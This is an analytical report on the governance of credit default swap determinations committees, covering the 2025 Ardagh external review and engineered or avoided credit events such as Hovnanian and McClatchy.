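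Judges might also be hard to assemble at short notice, and a buyer of protection needs to know promptly whether its hedge has paid. Of the 142 questions in the five years before the review, the committees answered about 20% within seven days and 57% within 30 days, which is quick by the standards of a court. But some hard questions took several months of repeated adjournments, and a panel that received such questions early might well save time on them. Simon Firth, the Linklaters partner who led the review, suggested that other lawyers could collect the material for the judges in advance.

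Some of those consulted worried that committee members would defer too much to a retired judge. Others feared that experienced members would confuse or mislead an outsider. Linklaters rejected both concerns, arguing that judges are used to absorbing complex material and hearing opposing views. Deference would do most harm if the lawyers who know the market stopped raising points that a newcomer might miss. But when members disagree about how to read the contract, deference to someone with no money at stake is much of what the regulators wanted.

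A similar worry was that committees would use an independent panel to avoid hard questions. Linklaters replied that this would not matter if the panel reached the right answer in good time. Referral would also take the decisions most open to suspicion away from conflicted members. But the committee would still choose which questions to refer, so a majority that thought it would win could keep a case from the panel.

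Boston Consulting Group sought the market's views on the proposals in 2024. ISDA reported broad support for many of them, though a significant minority objected to some. *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*, by the law firm Ashurst, lists the proposals that failed, including the trading levy. Without the levy, the independent members have no agreed source of funding.

| Proposal | Result of the consultation | Position in 2026 |
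|---|---|---|
| Separate body to control the rules | Broad support | Created in July 2025 |
| Up to three independent members | Broad support | Not adopted |
| Referral to an independent panel by simple majority | General support, but less than for independent members | Not adopted |
| Stricter conduct rules | General support, but less than for independent members | Not adopted |
| Published reasons for decisions | Broad support | Drafted |
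| Independent audits of members' compliance | Not approved | No mandate |
| Levy on swap trades | Not approved | No mandate |

### Who controls the reforms

Before the Governance Committee took over the rules, Firth told an industry forum that the system "marks its own homework" (IFR, *CDS panel set to add independent committee*). The Governance Committee may not take part in rulings. It began with ten banks, five investment funds and three infrastructure firms (two clearing houses and S&P Global). By July 2026, it had eight banks, five funds and five infrastructure firms (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2026).

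The separation applies to people more than to firms. ISDA's *Charter for the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee* (2026) bars a firm's main representative on a Determinations Committee from also representing it on the Governance Committee. It also bars a bank from sending anyone who reports to that person. But every firm on a Determinations Committee is entitled to a Governance Committee seat, and in July 2026, eight of the 11 firms that vote on European credit events had one.

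Those firms could stop a reform that would remove them from the process. A rule change needs approval from two-thirds, rounded down, of the members present in each of three groups: banks, funds and infrastructure firms. If all eight banks attend, five must approve the change, so four can block it. Five of the eight also vote on credit events. If all five funds attend, three can block it. Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO have seats on both bodies. The charter requires Governance Committee members with a conflict to leave the discussion, a stricter standard than the one for rulings on payouts. It does not specify whether a firm's own seat on a Determinations Committee counts as a conflict.

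So far the firms have not acted as if they were determined to keep their power. Linklaters found that fewer were willing to serve, because members need lawyers at short notice and risk lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. At its October meeting, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025) voted to seek a new administrator on the premise that the process would evolve to "generally remove market participant decision making". It did not specify what would replace the present system, partly to avoid ruling out bidders' ideas.

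S&P Global Market Intelligence, part of a group that already sat on the Governance Committee, won the role of secretary in June 2026. The infrastructure firms had recused themselves from the selection. S&P Global replaces an ISDA subsidiary that had been secretary since 2018, and its job is to run meetings, publish results and build a new website. Like its predecessor, it has no vote on credit events.

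ISDA's general counsel, Katherine Tew Darras, said at the time that S&P Global would help to implement "agreed structural changes", including a move towards a decision-making body without market participants. A month later, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious. It said the appointment did not mean that major structural changes had been approved, and that these would still need a 30-day public consultation and a supermajority vote. It also said the handover was planned for the autumn and that traders should not expect significant immediate changes to how the committees reach decisions.

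In February the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) discussed a faster route to external review, which was the idea closest to an independent panel. A Determinations Committee could vote to send a question straight to outside lawyers without first having to split on it. Members also considered giving the lawyers a set of agreed facts, because the existing procedure requires opposing sides and long submissions and risks becoming too expensive and adversarial. They left the matter for further work.

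## Appeal to an outside panel: the Ardagh case of 2025

External review by three outside lawyers is the closest thing the committees have to an appeal, but it covers only split votes. A ruling with at least 80% of the vote stands even if the losing firms object. The most detailed recent example is the case of Ardagh Packaging Finance, part of an Irish packaging group that restructured its debt in 2025. All 11 firms on the European committee agreed that the restructuring was a credit event, but they disagreed about when it had happened.

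### A restructuring in stages

The Ardagh group had three kinds of notes. Under an agreement of 28 July 2025, holders of the senior secured notes would exchange them for new second-lien notes, which rank lower. Holders of the senior unsecured notes and of the PIK notes, which another company in the group issued, would receive shares.

The agreement left the method open, according to the External Review Panel's *Decision*. If holders of 90% of each class consented, Ardagh could amend the notes, and their terms would bind the remaining holders to the change. With only 75%, it would need a court to approve the plan, and below that it would need another method. By 13 August, holders of 99% of both senior classes had signed up, but holders of only 82% of the PIK notes had done so. That month the committee voted 10 to 1 that no credit event had occurred.

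On 29 September Ardagh formally asked its noteholders for consent. A month later it had enough consents from the senior noteholders but was short of 90% on the PIK notes. It dealt with the PIK notes through a separate agreement and a court proceeding in Luxembourg, and completed the restructuring on 12 November.

### Eleven firms and four dates

Market participants asked the committee whether a credit event had occurred by 7 October, 27 October, 29 October and 5 November. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees published how each firm voted on these questions on 18 November, along with a vote on whether the event had occurred by 12 November. The last column below shows a January 2026 vote on whether Ardagh's unsecured notes counted in the auction.

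| Firm | By 7 or 27 October? | By 29 October or 5 November? | By 12 November? | Do the unsecured notes count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Barclays, BNP Paribas, Mizuho | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JPMorgan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citadel, Deutsche Bank, Elliott, Goldman Sachs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Citibank, PIMCO | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total | 4 to 7 | 5 to 6 | 11 to 0 | 9 to 2 |

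A few weeks' difference in the event date could decide whether a swap paid. A fund whose protection expired on 31 October would collect if the event had happened by 7 October, but receive nothing if it happened on 12 November. A fund that cancelled its swap in late October, at a price that assumed no event had happened yet, might have given up a payout.

The date also affected the size of the payout, which depends on the cheapest bond that counts in the auction. The unsecured notes still existed on 7 October, but by the end of 12 November they had become shares. During the debt talks, Alderson reported in *Ardagh to deliver?* that traders feared the swaps could become worthless if no unsecured notes remained to deliver. Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan's *Written Materials in Support of the “No” Position* acknowledges that some firms on the "yes" side had the same concern. An early date therefore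 suited buyers of protection in general, although outsiders cannot tell which of the 11 firms were buyers.

### Who chooses the reviewers

ISDA's *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) sets out how the committee forms a panel. Any ISDA member can nominate someone to a regional pool of reviewers, and the committee confirms the nomination by simple majority. Candidates must be senior barristers or judges, or have at least ten years' relevant experience at a high level. The rules exclude anyone who has worked for a committee member in the past three years. Reviewers must also disclose conflicts of interest, including any investment in the borrower.

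If the committee is unanimous, it then picks three reviewers from the pool. Otherwise it can exclude names by an 80% vote, and the secretary fills the remaining places at random. This gives each side of a split committee a veto over the other's favourite, but it offers less protection against an interest that all the members share.

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *External Review Panel List* (2018) has only four available names for Europe, including the barristers Adrian Beltrami and Timothy Howe. The committee began looking for reviewers on 22 October. At its meeting on 3 November, as the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees recorded, it voted 11 to 0 both to add a third barrister, Stephen Robins, to the pool and to appoint all three to the case.

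Robins, a judge, was added to the list on the day of the appointment. That would look bad if one side had done it alone, but both sides voted for Robins before either knew how the panel would rule. The committee's longer-term influence over the pool is a more serious concern, because the committee reviews the list every year and can remove a reviewer by an 80% vote. But referrals are so rare that few barristers can depend on the work.

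The members on each side choose and pay their own advocates. The reviewers may not speak to one side's advocate without giving the other a chance to take part. Any ISDA member can file a brief. The panel received four sets of written arguments for "yes" and two for "no".

Linklaters, which had reviewed the whole committee system in 2024, acted for six of the seven firms that voted "no" on the first date. Kleinberg Kaplan acted for the seventh, Elliott. Simon Firth, who led the 2024 review, is one of the lawyers on the "no" brief, which cites Firth's textbook as an authority.

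This shows how few people know these contracts well and how many of them work for the firms that trade them. Even Athanassios Diplas, one of the committees' designers, was on the 2018 list of reviewers for the Americas. The rules keep recent employees of committee members out of the pool, but they do not exclude outside lawyers who have advised those members. None of this shows that Linklaters' review was slanted. Linklaters finished it about 18 months before the dispute began, and it recommended independent members and stricter conduct rules, which would have reduced the power of the firms it later represented. The brief also doesn't reveal Linklaters' own view of the contract, since lawyers argue the case their clients give them.

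### A choice between two answers

The panel must choose one of the positions put to it, "without alteration", as the better answer. A decision needs two of the three reviewers, and the committee automatically adopts it. The committee majority's position gets no extra weight, so the panel could overrule the seven firms that had voted "no".

Forcing a choice prevents the panel from compromising to please both sides, and it gives the market a definite answer. It can also leave the panel with two poor options. If the only question had been about 7 October and the reviewers had thought the event happened on 28 October, they could have answered "no" but could not have supplied that date. The four questions gave them several dates to choose from. The reviewers could also write their own reasons, and they rejected one of the winning side's two main arguments.

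The panel must normally decide within five business days of the deadline for written arguments, but the committee can change the timetable. In this case the deadline was 2 December and the panel ruled on 15 December, ten weeks after the first question.

### How repeated votes changed the evidence

The reviewers may use only information that the committee had, or that was public, when it voted. This rule keeps a losing side from saving its best evidence for the appeal. But the committee can change what the reviewers see by voting again, and it voted on the first Ardagh question three times.

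According to the public log kept by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, two more questions, about later dates, arrived after the first vote failed on 20 October. The rules barred the committee from discussing them while a related question was under review. On 30 October the committee considered withdrawing the first question but concluded that it could not, because withdrawal requires new information relevant to the question and Ardagh's latest announcements concerned events after 7 October.

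Five days later the committee reversed that reading by 7 votes to 4, with Citibank, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and PIMCO opposed. The majority argued that the withdrawal power exists to let the committee and the panel consider all the facts. The committee then voted on four dates together, failed to reach 80% on any of them and sent all four to review.

Ardagh completed its restructuring a few days later. The panel could not have relied on the completion announcements unless the questions went back to the committee first. So the committee withdrew all four questions, held the votes shown in the table and referred the questions to the panel again. It said the panel could now consider all the public information either side submitted.

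This was a sensible repair, and the final vote to withdraw the first two questions was unanimous. But the power to withdraw questions can still be misused. Six of the 11 firms can withdraw a question whenever relevant new information appears, although settling one takes nine. A majority that expected to lose could use a minor announcement to delay the decision.

Repeated voting could not give the panel the most important document, the consent solicitation statement in which Ardagh set out the terms and conditions of its request to noteholders. The committee decided that the statement was not public, so neither side could use it, though noteholders who also traded the swaps could presumably have read it. The panel had to rule on when noteholders became bound by their consents, and it relied on the summary in Ardagh's press release. Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan argued that the legal effect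 of a consent depended on the statement, then had to argue from what its terms probably were.

In July 2026, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee mandated rules on confidential documents to address gaps of this kind. The rules could let the committees' lawyers read such documents even where the members cannot, and might require investors in a later auction to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading them. The resolution does not mention external reviewers. Unless the new rules cover them, a committee could split over a document that the appeal panel cannot see.

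### Clear tests and tests of degree

The panel unanimously answered "yes" for 7 October, which settled the later dates as well. The dispute turned on the definition of a restructuring, which requires a concession by bondholders such as a cut in principal or a delay in repayment. The concession can become a credit event in three ways, which the panel called limbs:

1. It occurs in a form that binds all holders.
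2. The borrower, or a government, agrees it with enough holders to bind all of them.
3. The borrower, or a government, announces it in a form that binds all holders.

Both sides accepted that only the second limb could apply. The "yes" side first argued that an agreement counted as soon as its signatories had the power to bind all the other holders, even if they had not yet used it. The panel disagreed because the other two limbs apply only when every holder is actually bound, and it saw no reason for the second to be so different.

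The second "yes" argument succeeded. Under English law, a contract can bind the parties before the conditions for carrying it out are met. If holders of 90% of the notes have made a binding agreement to accept shares, the terms of the notes extend that agreement to the other 10%, even if the exchange still needs, say, a regulator's approval.

In a written brief, the "no" side argued that an agreement bound all the noteholders only after every condition had been met. At the hearing, its barrister proposed a softer test, which ignored conditions that were merely administrative, procedural or a formality.

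The panel rejected the softer test because it would make the answer depend on how serious each remaining condition was, which the definitions provide no scale for measuring. During the hearing the barrister also asked whether a condition was "material", whether it was likely to be met and whether the borrower controlled it. The panel wrote that "a test which can be expressed in six formulations is not attractive." Even a single agreed wording would have required facts that the committee often lacks. Here it did not know which conditions were still outstanding.

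The appeal to certainty was awkward for the "no" side because it had used the same argument. Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan had objected that a test based on estimating how likely conditions were to be met would be imprecise and hard to apply, but their own exception for formalities required a similar judgement.

The panel's preference for clear rules explains why it rejected the middle position, but not why it rejected the strict test in the written brief. That test, under which every condition had to be met, was also clear. The panel rejected it because of the wording. If an agreement counted only once nothing remained to be done, the second limb would add almost nothing to the first.

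The panel accepted the risk that, under the chosen test, a swap can pay out on a restructuring that later collapses. It compared this with the definition of bankruptcy, which can cover a winding-up petition even if a court dismisses it after 31 days. The "no" side had warned that early settlement could also underpay buyers, because bond prices do not fully reflect a restructuring that may still fail. This did little harm here because the auction came months after the restructuring was completed, but it could matter in another case.

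The test was clear, but the panel still had to use judgement to decide when the July plan had become a binding agreement. It chose 29 September, reasoning that from then on Ardagh could carry out each part of the restructuring separately and that the senior noteholders were already obliged to consent. The "no" side read the same announcement as describing a single transaction that would go ahead as a whole or not at all.

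The two sides had disagreed over whether swaps should pay early, as a signal of distress, or only when a restructuring was nearly certain. The reviewers acknowledged that they had no data or expert evidence on this question and so could not reach an informed view. The rules allow a voting member to ask for witness evidence, so the gap was avoidable, although the short timetable discourages such requests.

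Earlier rulings were little help either. The "no" side cited decisions on Ukraine, Novo Banco and several other borrowers as proof that the committees had always waited for conditions to be met, but the panel found the published information on those cases too "skeletal" to rely on. This is a practical argument for publishing fuller reasons, so that later adjudicators can tell which facts mattered.

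### The fight over which bonds counted

The panel's decision on the date left the payout unsettled. In December the committee put the unsecured notes on its provisional list of bonds for the auction, and Arini Capital Management challenged their inclusion. Arini was one of Ardagh's largest creditors and had played a major role in the restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Arini Contests Use of Ardagh’s Unsecured Bonds in CDS Auction* (2025). Bloomberg's *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh’s Auction* (2026) reported that it had also sold protection on Ardagh. So a firm that had helped to shape the credit event was arguing for a smaller payout on it, although it did so openly and had no vote.

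Arini relied on the panel's own finding that all holders were bound from 29 September to exchange the notes for shares. A bond counts only if the borrower still owes principal on it, so Arini argued that counting the notes as debt would turn them into "Schrödinger's Obligations", a phrase quoted in The Irish Times' *Fund contests use of Ardagh bonds in CDS auction* (2026).

Two investment firms replied. Tresidor Investment Management (2026) argued that the terms of the notes changed only on 12 November, not when the change was agreed. If Ardagh had collapsed in October, the noteholders could still have claimed the full face value. Milbank (2026), a law firm writing for Laurion Capital Management, pointed to US bankruptcies such as those of Neiman Marcus and Frontier Communications, where bonds had counted even though their holders had already agreed to take shares. Arini objected that none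 of the earlier cases involved a restructuring credit event.

The committee rejected the challenge on 9 January by 9 votes to 2, the narrowest margin that could settle it. Citadel, Deutsche Bank, Elliott and Goldman Sachs had opposed the earlier dates but supported this result, which favoured buyers. This is modest evidence that they were not simply voting to keep payouts low. However, their positions may have changed between the votes, and the legal question was different.

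Because the notes no longer existed, the committee used a discretionary power to let traders deliver the shares instead. The EMEA Determinations Committee's *EMEA DC Meeting Statement* (2026) for 30 January explains that a buyer could have delivered the notes themselves in early October, so leaving them out would have been unfair. The committee's *Final List* (2026) includes the unsecured notes and the new second-lien notes but not the old secured ones. The committee approved the auction terms with nine votes in favour, Goldman Sachs against and Deutsche Bank abstaining.

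The inclusion of the shares could change the payout greatly. Each €1 million of unsecured notes corresponded to 46,240 shares. Suppose that bidders valued the shares at €5 each and the second-lien notes at 90% of face value (both prices are invented). On €10 million of protection:

Shares count: €10 million − (462,400 × €5) = about €7.7 million

Only second-lien notes count: €10 million − €9 million = €1 million

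The committee scheduled the auction for 11 March 2026. Its log of the case, closed on 27 April, does not include a final price. A restructuring swap of this type settles only if the buyer or the seller sends a notice in time, so payment was not automatic. At its 24 February meeting, the committee also cut the minimum number of opening price submissions to four, since only four dealers might take part (EMEA Determinations Committee, *EMEA DC Meeting Statement*, 2026). Anyone who received the shares might have to join a shareholders' agreement, which some institutions could not do.

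Both sides in the bond dispute warned of manipulation. The 2014 definitions let protection buyers deliver whatever their bonds had turned into if the borrower was a government or a bank, but not if it was an ordinary company. According to Linklaters and Kleinberg Kaplan, the drafters worried that bondholders with protection might accept poor restructuring terms because the seller would cover their losses. Milbank replied that the committee could refuse to use its discretion in a blatant case, and that a restructuring counts only if it results from a real decline in the borrower's creditworthiness. Tresidor Investment Management warned that if the shares never counted, bondholders who had sold protection could design a restructuring that left no representative bond for the auction.

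In the same July 2026 resolutions, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee asked a technical forum to consider extending the rule for governments and banks to all standard European corporate swaps. That would weaken the incentive Tresidor described, but it would bring back the one the drafters tried to avoid in 2014.

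## Defaults arranged or prevented for the sake of the swap

Both sides in the Ardagh dispute warned that investors might strike deals to change what a swap pays. Several investors had already struck such deals with other companies. In the best-known kind, which GSO used with Codere, a fund that holds protection offers a company cheap financing if it misses a payment it could have made. The fund then recovers the cost from the firms that sold the protection.

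### When the bargain pays

Let N be the amount of protection the fund holds, R the auction price per dollar of face value, p the probability that the committee accepts the event, and C the cost to the fund of the favour it does the company. On average, the fund comes out ahead if:

p × N × (1 − R) > C

Suppose N is $300 million and R is 0.5. A credit event then pays the fund $150 million. If the fund is certain of the ruling, it can afford to spend up to that amount on a favour. If it puts the chance of that ruling at 80%, the limit falls to $120 million.

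Now suppose the favour is a below-market loan that costs the fund $60 million and is worth the same amount to the company:

| | Committee accepts the event | Committee rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | +$90 million | −$60 million |
| Company | +$60 million | +$60 million |
| Protection sellers | −$150 million | 0 |

Each column adds up to zero, so the bargain creates no money. If the committee accepts the event, the sellers pay for both the company's cheap loan and the fund's profit. At this price, the fund needs a better than 40% chance of a favourable ruling to expect a profit.

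The table leaves out the fees for the protection and any legal bills or reputational damage the default causes the company. A fund that bought its protection long ago has already committed to the fees, but one that buys protection for the deal has to subtract them from its profit. In Bloomberg View's *Blackstone May Do Its Cleverest CDS Trade Again*, the columnist Matt Levine imagines a fund that pays $10 million for $100 million of protection and engineers a $55 million payout, leaving $45 million that it can split evenly with the company. Funds that buy later make less, because rumours of a deal push up the price of protection.

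The company also has to keep the default small. Loan agreements often let a lender demand its money back if the borrower defaults on other debts above a set amount. A missed payment of $1 million or more triggers the standard North American swap, and that is usually far below the threshold in the loan agreements. A company can therefore trigger its swaps without giving its other lenders the right to demand repayment.

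A low auction price matters as much as the default. If the company's bonds are worth 95 cents on the dollar, $300 million of protection pays only $15 million. The bargain therefore works best with a company that is already in trouble or is willing to issue a new bond that will trade cheaply.

### Codere and iHeart

The betting company Codere was in serious financial trouble in 2013. It had an interest payment due on 15 August, with a 30-day grace period. The NUS Risk Management Institute, a credit research centre in Singapore, reported that Codere had a €99 million loan from GSO and another investor, Canyon Partners, whose terms required Codere to repay the loan if it paid the interest. Codere paid a penalty to amend the loan's early-repayment terms, and the loan grew by €35 million.

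Codere paid the interest a few days late, and its bonds fetched 54.5 cents on the dollar in the auction. GSO reportedly received $15.6 million (Carruzzo, Zide and King, 2018, *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies*), which implies that it held about $34 million of protection. Although the default was artificial, the low price of the debt was real, since Levine points out that Codere's other bonds stayed in the mid to high 50s even after the loan.

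iHeartCommunications, a US radio company with about $20 billion of debt, is an exception to this pattern. In December 2016, $250 million of its notes fell due. Its parent, iHeartMedia (2016), announced that iHeart would pay outside holders their $192.9 million in full but would not pay the $57.1 million it owed to its own subsidiary, Clear Channel Holdings. Not paying the subsidiary kept at least $500 million of the company's older notes outstanding. Below that level, iHeart would have had to give some of its lenders a claim on more of its assets.

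No protection buyer is known to have paid iHeart to miss the payment, so it was not an engineered event in the strict sense. Sellers still had to pay because of a missed payment that hurt no outside creditor, and GSO took an idea from the case. The auction price in February 2017 was 35.5 cents on the dollar, and about $154 million changed hands, which implies about $239 million of protection after offsetting trades.

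### Hovnanian

Hovnanian, a large US homebuilder, had plenty of cash at the end of 2017, but the terms of some of its bonds barred it from using that cash to redeem most of its notes due in 2019, so it had to refinance them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) traces the plan for a deliberate default to Ryan Mollett, a senior manager at GSO. The iHeart default inspired Mollett to look for a company that would miss a payment to its own subsidiary in return for cheap financing.

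GSO lent Hovnanian $132.5 million at 5% and promised further credit. Sunrise, a Hovnanian subsidiary, bought $26 million of the company's 8% notes. Hovnanian then promised, in the terms of its new bonds, not to pay Sunrise the interest due on 1 May 2018, so no outside noteholder would lose money. The missed payment would be half a year's interest on the $26 million, or $1.04 million, just over the $1 million needed to trigger the swaps.

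The plan also needed a cheap bond, because almost all of Hovnanian's debt traded near its face value. In exchange for $170.2 million of the old notes, investors received $26.5 million in cash, $90.6 million of new notes paying 13.5% and $90.1 million of new notes paying 5% until 2040 (Builder, *Hovnanian Completes Debt Restructuring*). The 5% notes were meant to trade cheaply, since few investors would pay full price for a 22-year bond at that rate from a risky company. The generous rate on the 13.5% notes made the package attractive as a whole. The court found that GSO and Hovnanian combined the two kinds of notes partly to maximize GSO's payout.

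K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) puts GSO's protection at $333 million and reports that some observers expected the 2040 notes to trade at 50 cents. They fell further. On 26 March 2018, Kramer Levin recorded a price of 32.276, while Hovnanian's next cheapest bond was at about 82. If the auction had followed those prices, the new notes would have almost quadrupled GSO's payout:

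Without the 2040 notes: $333 million × (1 − 0.82) = about $60 million

With the 2040 notes: $333 million × (1 − 0.32) = about $226 million

Solus Alternative Asset Management, a hedge fund that had sold $260.5 million of protection on Hovnanian, sued both companies and asked the court to stop the deal. Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused on 29 January 2018 because a preliminary injunction requires a harm that money cannot repair, and Solus could recover its losses as damages if it later won. Solus also argued that copycat deals would destroy the swap market. The judge replied that the market's members could change the rules through ISDA. She did not decide whether the deal was manipulation.

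Hovnanian and GSO closed the refinancing three days later. On 11 April, ISDA's board criticized narrowly tailored defaults, and on 24 April, three divisions of the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2018), warned that manufactured credit events "may constitute market manipulation". Hovnanian still skipped the payment to Sunrise on 1 May, which started a 30-day grace period.

The two funds settled on 30 May, just before that period ran out. GSO let Hovnanian make the payment, which it did the same day, and agreed not to support any future failure to pay by the company. Solus dropped its lawsuit. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018) reports that Hovnanian paid nothing towards the settlement and kept the cheap financing, even though the swaps paid nothing, as in the right-hand column of the table. GSO may not have borne the whole cost of that financing,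 since Carruzzo and colleagues presume that the protection sellers paid GSO to settle.

### What an unbiased committee could have done

The settlement meant that the committee never had to rule on Hovnanian, but its earlier reasoning on iHeart shows how it would probably have approached the question. Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Americas DC Meeting Statement December 21, 2016* (2016) takes the definition of a failure to pay one element at a time:

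| Element of the definition | iHeart, December 2016 | Hovnanian, if it had not paid |
|---|---|---|
| A payment was due | Principal, on 15 December | Interest, on 1 May |
| Any grace period had expired | Three business days, ending on 20 December | 30 days, ending on 31 May |
| The amount was at least $1 million | $57.1 million | $1.04 million |
| The borrower still owed it under the terms of the debt | The subsidiary kept its right to repayment | The subsidiary said it had kept its right to interest |

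The borrower's reasons were irrelevant, as in the Codere case, and the definition does not mention its ability to pay or the creditor's identity. Opponents of a payout on iHeart argued that the subsidiary's promise not to enforce the debt had in effect changed the payment date. The committee answered that nobody had amended the notes and that the subsidiary had expressly kept its claim. It also found that the failure had occurred in time to trigger a payout on swaps that expired on 20 December, the day the grace period ended.

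The Hovnanian question would have been slightly harder. Solus asked the court to declare that Sunrise had waived the missed interest, because without a debt there could be no failure to pay. An honest adjudicator could have considered that argument, but if Sunrise's claim to the interest was valid, the adjudicator would have had to invent a new condition to rule against GSO.

ISDA's board said that the committee's process does not allow members to consider intent or good faith. K&L Gates reports that on 20 April 2018 the committee declined to take up a question about whether it could exclude a bond that would make the auction price artificially low. Replacing the members with independent lawyers would not have removed the limit on what they could consider.

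A literal reading can also favour protection sellers. Soon after the iHeart ruling, unnamed traders asked the committee to find a credit event at MBIA Insurance, which had acquired some of the notes it had insured. They argued that the committee should presume the notes were unpaid. But MBIA and the notes' trustee had documented that MBIA owed nothing more, and Carruzzo and colleagues report that the committee easily found no credit event.

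The Hovnanian case could also have given a voting member a conflict of interest. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that vote on credit events, had sold protection on the company. Bloomberg reported that Goldman got rid of most of the position in May 2018 and that GSO took a large part of it. A bank still holding such a position at the end of May would have had a financial reason to favour the waiver argument.

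### Deals that help protection sellers

A protection seller can make the opposite bargain by financing a company to prevent a default. The seller gains if the expected payout it avoids exceeds its loss on the financing. For example, a seller of $300 million of protection might lose $150 million if the company defaulted before the swaps expired. If default were otherwise certain, the seller could lose $40 million on a rescue loan and still be $110 million better off, even if the company failed the day after the swaps expired.

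RadioShack, the US electronics chain, is the usual example. It obtained rescue financing in October 2014, and some of the firms behind it had reportedly sold protection that expired in December. RadioShack filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. A loan to a failing retailer can also be an honest bet on its recovery, so the timing alone does not prove that the swaps motivated the loan.

Solus tried a version of this in November 2017, when it offered Hovnanian a below-market loan of its own. Under its terms, if Hovnanian missed any payment in a way that counted as a credit event, it would also be in default on Solus's loan. Hovnanian chose GSO's offer because the terms were better. At an auction price of 50 cents, GSO stood to collect about $167 million and Solus to lose about $130 million, so GSO could afford to bid more.

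Carruzzo and colleagues foresee more contests of this kind, in which buyers and sellers compete to offer the company the best financing. The company's decision would depend on how concentrated each side is. Ten sellers with $30 million of protection each have as much at stake together as one buyer with $300 million, but each would rather let the others pay for the rescue. Carruzzo and colleagues also raise the possibility that a company could threaten to default to extract money from the sellers.

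Sellers have another option that doesn't depend on how long the company survives. Fletcher distinguishes avoiding a default from negating one. If a company moves its debt to another entity, the swaps may refer to a borrower with no debt left to default on. Traders call these orphan swaps. The buyer keeps paying fees for protection that has become almost worthless.

McClatchy, a US newspaper publisher, came close to this in 2018. Almost $500 million of protection on the company was outstanding, net of offsetting trades. Chatham Asset Management, a hedge fund that appeared to have sold protection, also appeared to own nearly all of McClatchy's $365 million of unsecured debentures. On 26 April McClatchy announced that Chatham would lend $418.5 million to a new finance company, which would fund the repurchase of the debentures. The finance company would also take on other new debt to replace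 McClatchy's secured notes.

If the new company had taken over at least a quarter of McClatchy's existing debt, the swaps would have moved to the new company with some of that debt. Instead, the new company would issue new debt and McClatchy would pay off the old, so the swaps would stay with McClatchy, the parent, which would owe very little. Protection on McClatchy quickly lost almost 70% of its value.

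McClatchy then offered to guarantee the new debt, which removed the risk of orphan swaps but did not return the price of protection to its old level. In a third version, McClatchy agreed to issue the debt itself. Carruzzo and colleagues attribute this change mainly to protection buyers who offered to provide some of the money. They say it is unclear whether the first plan was meant to affect the swaps, although Bloomberg found that traders believed it was. The committee would not have blocked that plan, because it rules on credit events and the plan would have made one unlikely.

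Protection sellers can also reduce the payout without preventing the default. In April 2018 ESL Investments, a large shareholder and creditor of the retailer Sears, proposed a refinancing in which Sears would buy back some of its long-dated unsecured bonds. The price of the bonds roughly doubled, to about 70 cents on the dollar. On $10 million of protection, a rise in the auction price from 35 to 70 cents would cut the payout from $6.5 million to $3 million. ESL's proposal may have had nothing to do with swaps, but a protection seller could make the same proposal to reduce its payout.

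### Windstream and the creditor who wants a default

A creditor normally wants the borrower to survive, but one with enough credit default swap protection can profit from a default. Suppose a fund owns $50 million of a company's bonds, bought at face value, and holds $200 million of protection. If the company defaults and the auction price is 40 cents on the dollar, the fund loses $30 million on the bonds and collects $120 million on the swaps. It can use its rights as a bondholder to press for the default.

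Traders suspected Aurelius Capital Management, a hedge fund that owned notes of the US telecoms company Windstream, of seeking a default to profit from credit default swaps. In 2015 Windstream had moved much of its network to a separate company and leased it back. Aurelius argued in 2017 that this deal broke a promise in the terms of its notes, although Windstream had not missed a payment. A federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled in favour of the noteholders on 15 February 2019. Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

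Codere and GSO had agreed on the default in advance, but Windstream fought its default in court. A court with no stake in the swaps found that Windstream had committed a real breach, and the bankruptcy was real too. If Aurelius did hold a large amount of protection, its financial interest affected whether anyone enforced the promise but had no bearing on whether Windstream had broken it. An adjudicator cannot remove that influence on enforcement by reading the contract more carefully. Refusing to pay out on the swaps would also hurt buyers who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had suffered a real loss.

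### The case for a lawful bargain

GSO defended the Hovnanian deal on grounds of consent and disclosure. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, GSO Capital Partners (2018) argued that Solus was a sophisticated trader that had sold protection under standard terms, which did not prohibit the deal. GSO also said that Solus had known about two earlier cases in which the committee found a credit event, had itself offered Hovnanian a cheap loan to influence the same swaps, and had complained only after losing.

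The borrower clearly benefited by replacing debt due in 2019 with debt due years later, at a lower cost than the market would otherwise have offered. Carruzzo and colleagues make a similar point about Codere, where the payout indirectly brought cash from protection sellers into a company that might have failed without it.

GSO's expert witness, Robert Selvaggio, argued that traders could estimate the risk of an arranged default and charge for it, as they do with other risks. The terms of a company's debts and its need for money are usually public. Engineered defaults had occurred since 2013 without destroying the market, and the chance of unusual profits had attracted new traders.

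### The case for manipulation

Solus Alternative Asset Management's *Complaint* (2018) called the cheap loan a bribe. It compared the deal to burning down a house for the insurance, except that here a third party had insured the house and paid the owner to burn it. Hovnanian's executives had told investors in 2016 that their first priority was to have enough money to repay the company's debts. Solus said it had relied on such statements when it sold protection.

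Robert Pickel, a former chief executive of ISDA, testified that swap prices are based on the assumption that companies try to avoid default. If manufactured defaults spread, he argued, nobody could price protection. IFR noted that Solus's lawyers were paying Pickel $900 an hour, but others with no role in the case had similar concerns. Robin Powers, a derivatives lawyer, thought the deal looked legal "on its face" but expected it to make investors less willing to sell protection.

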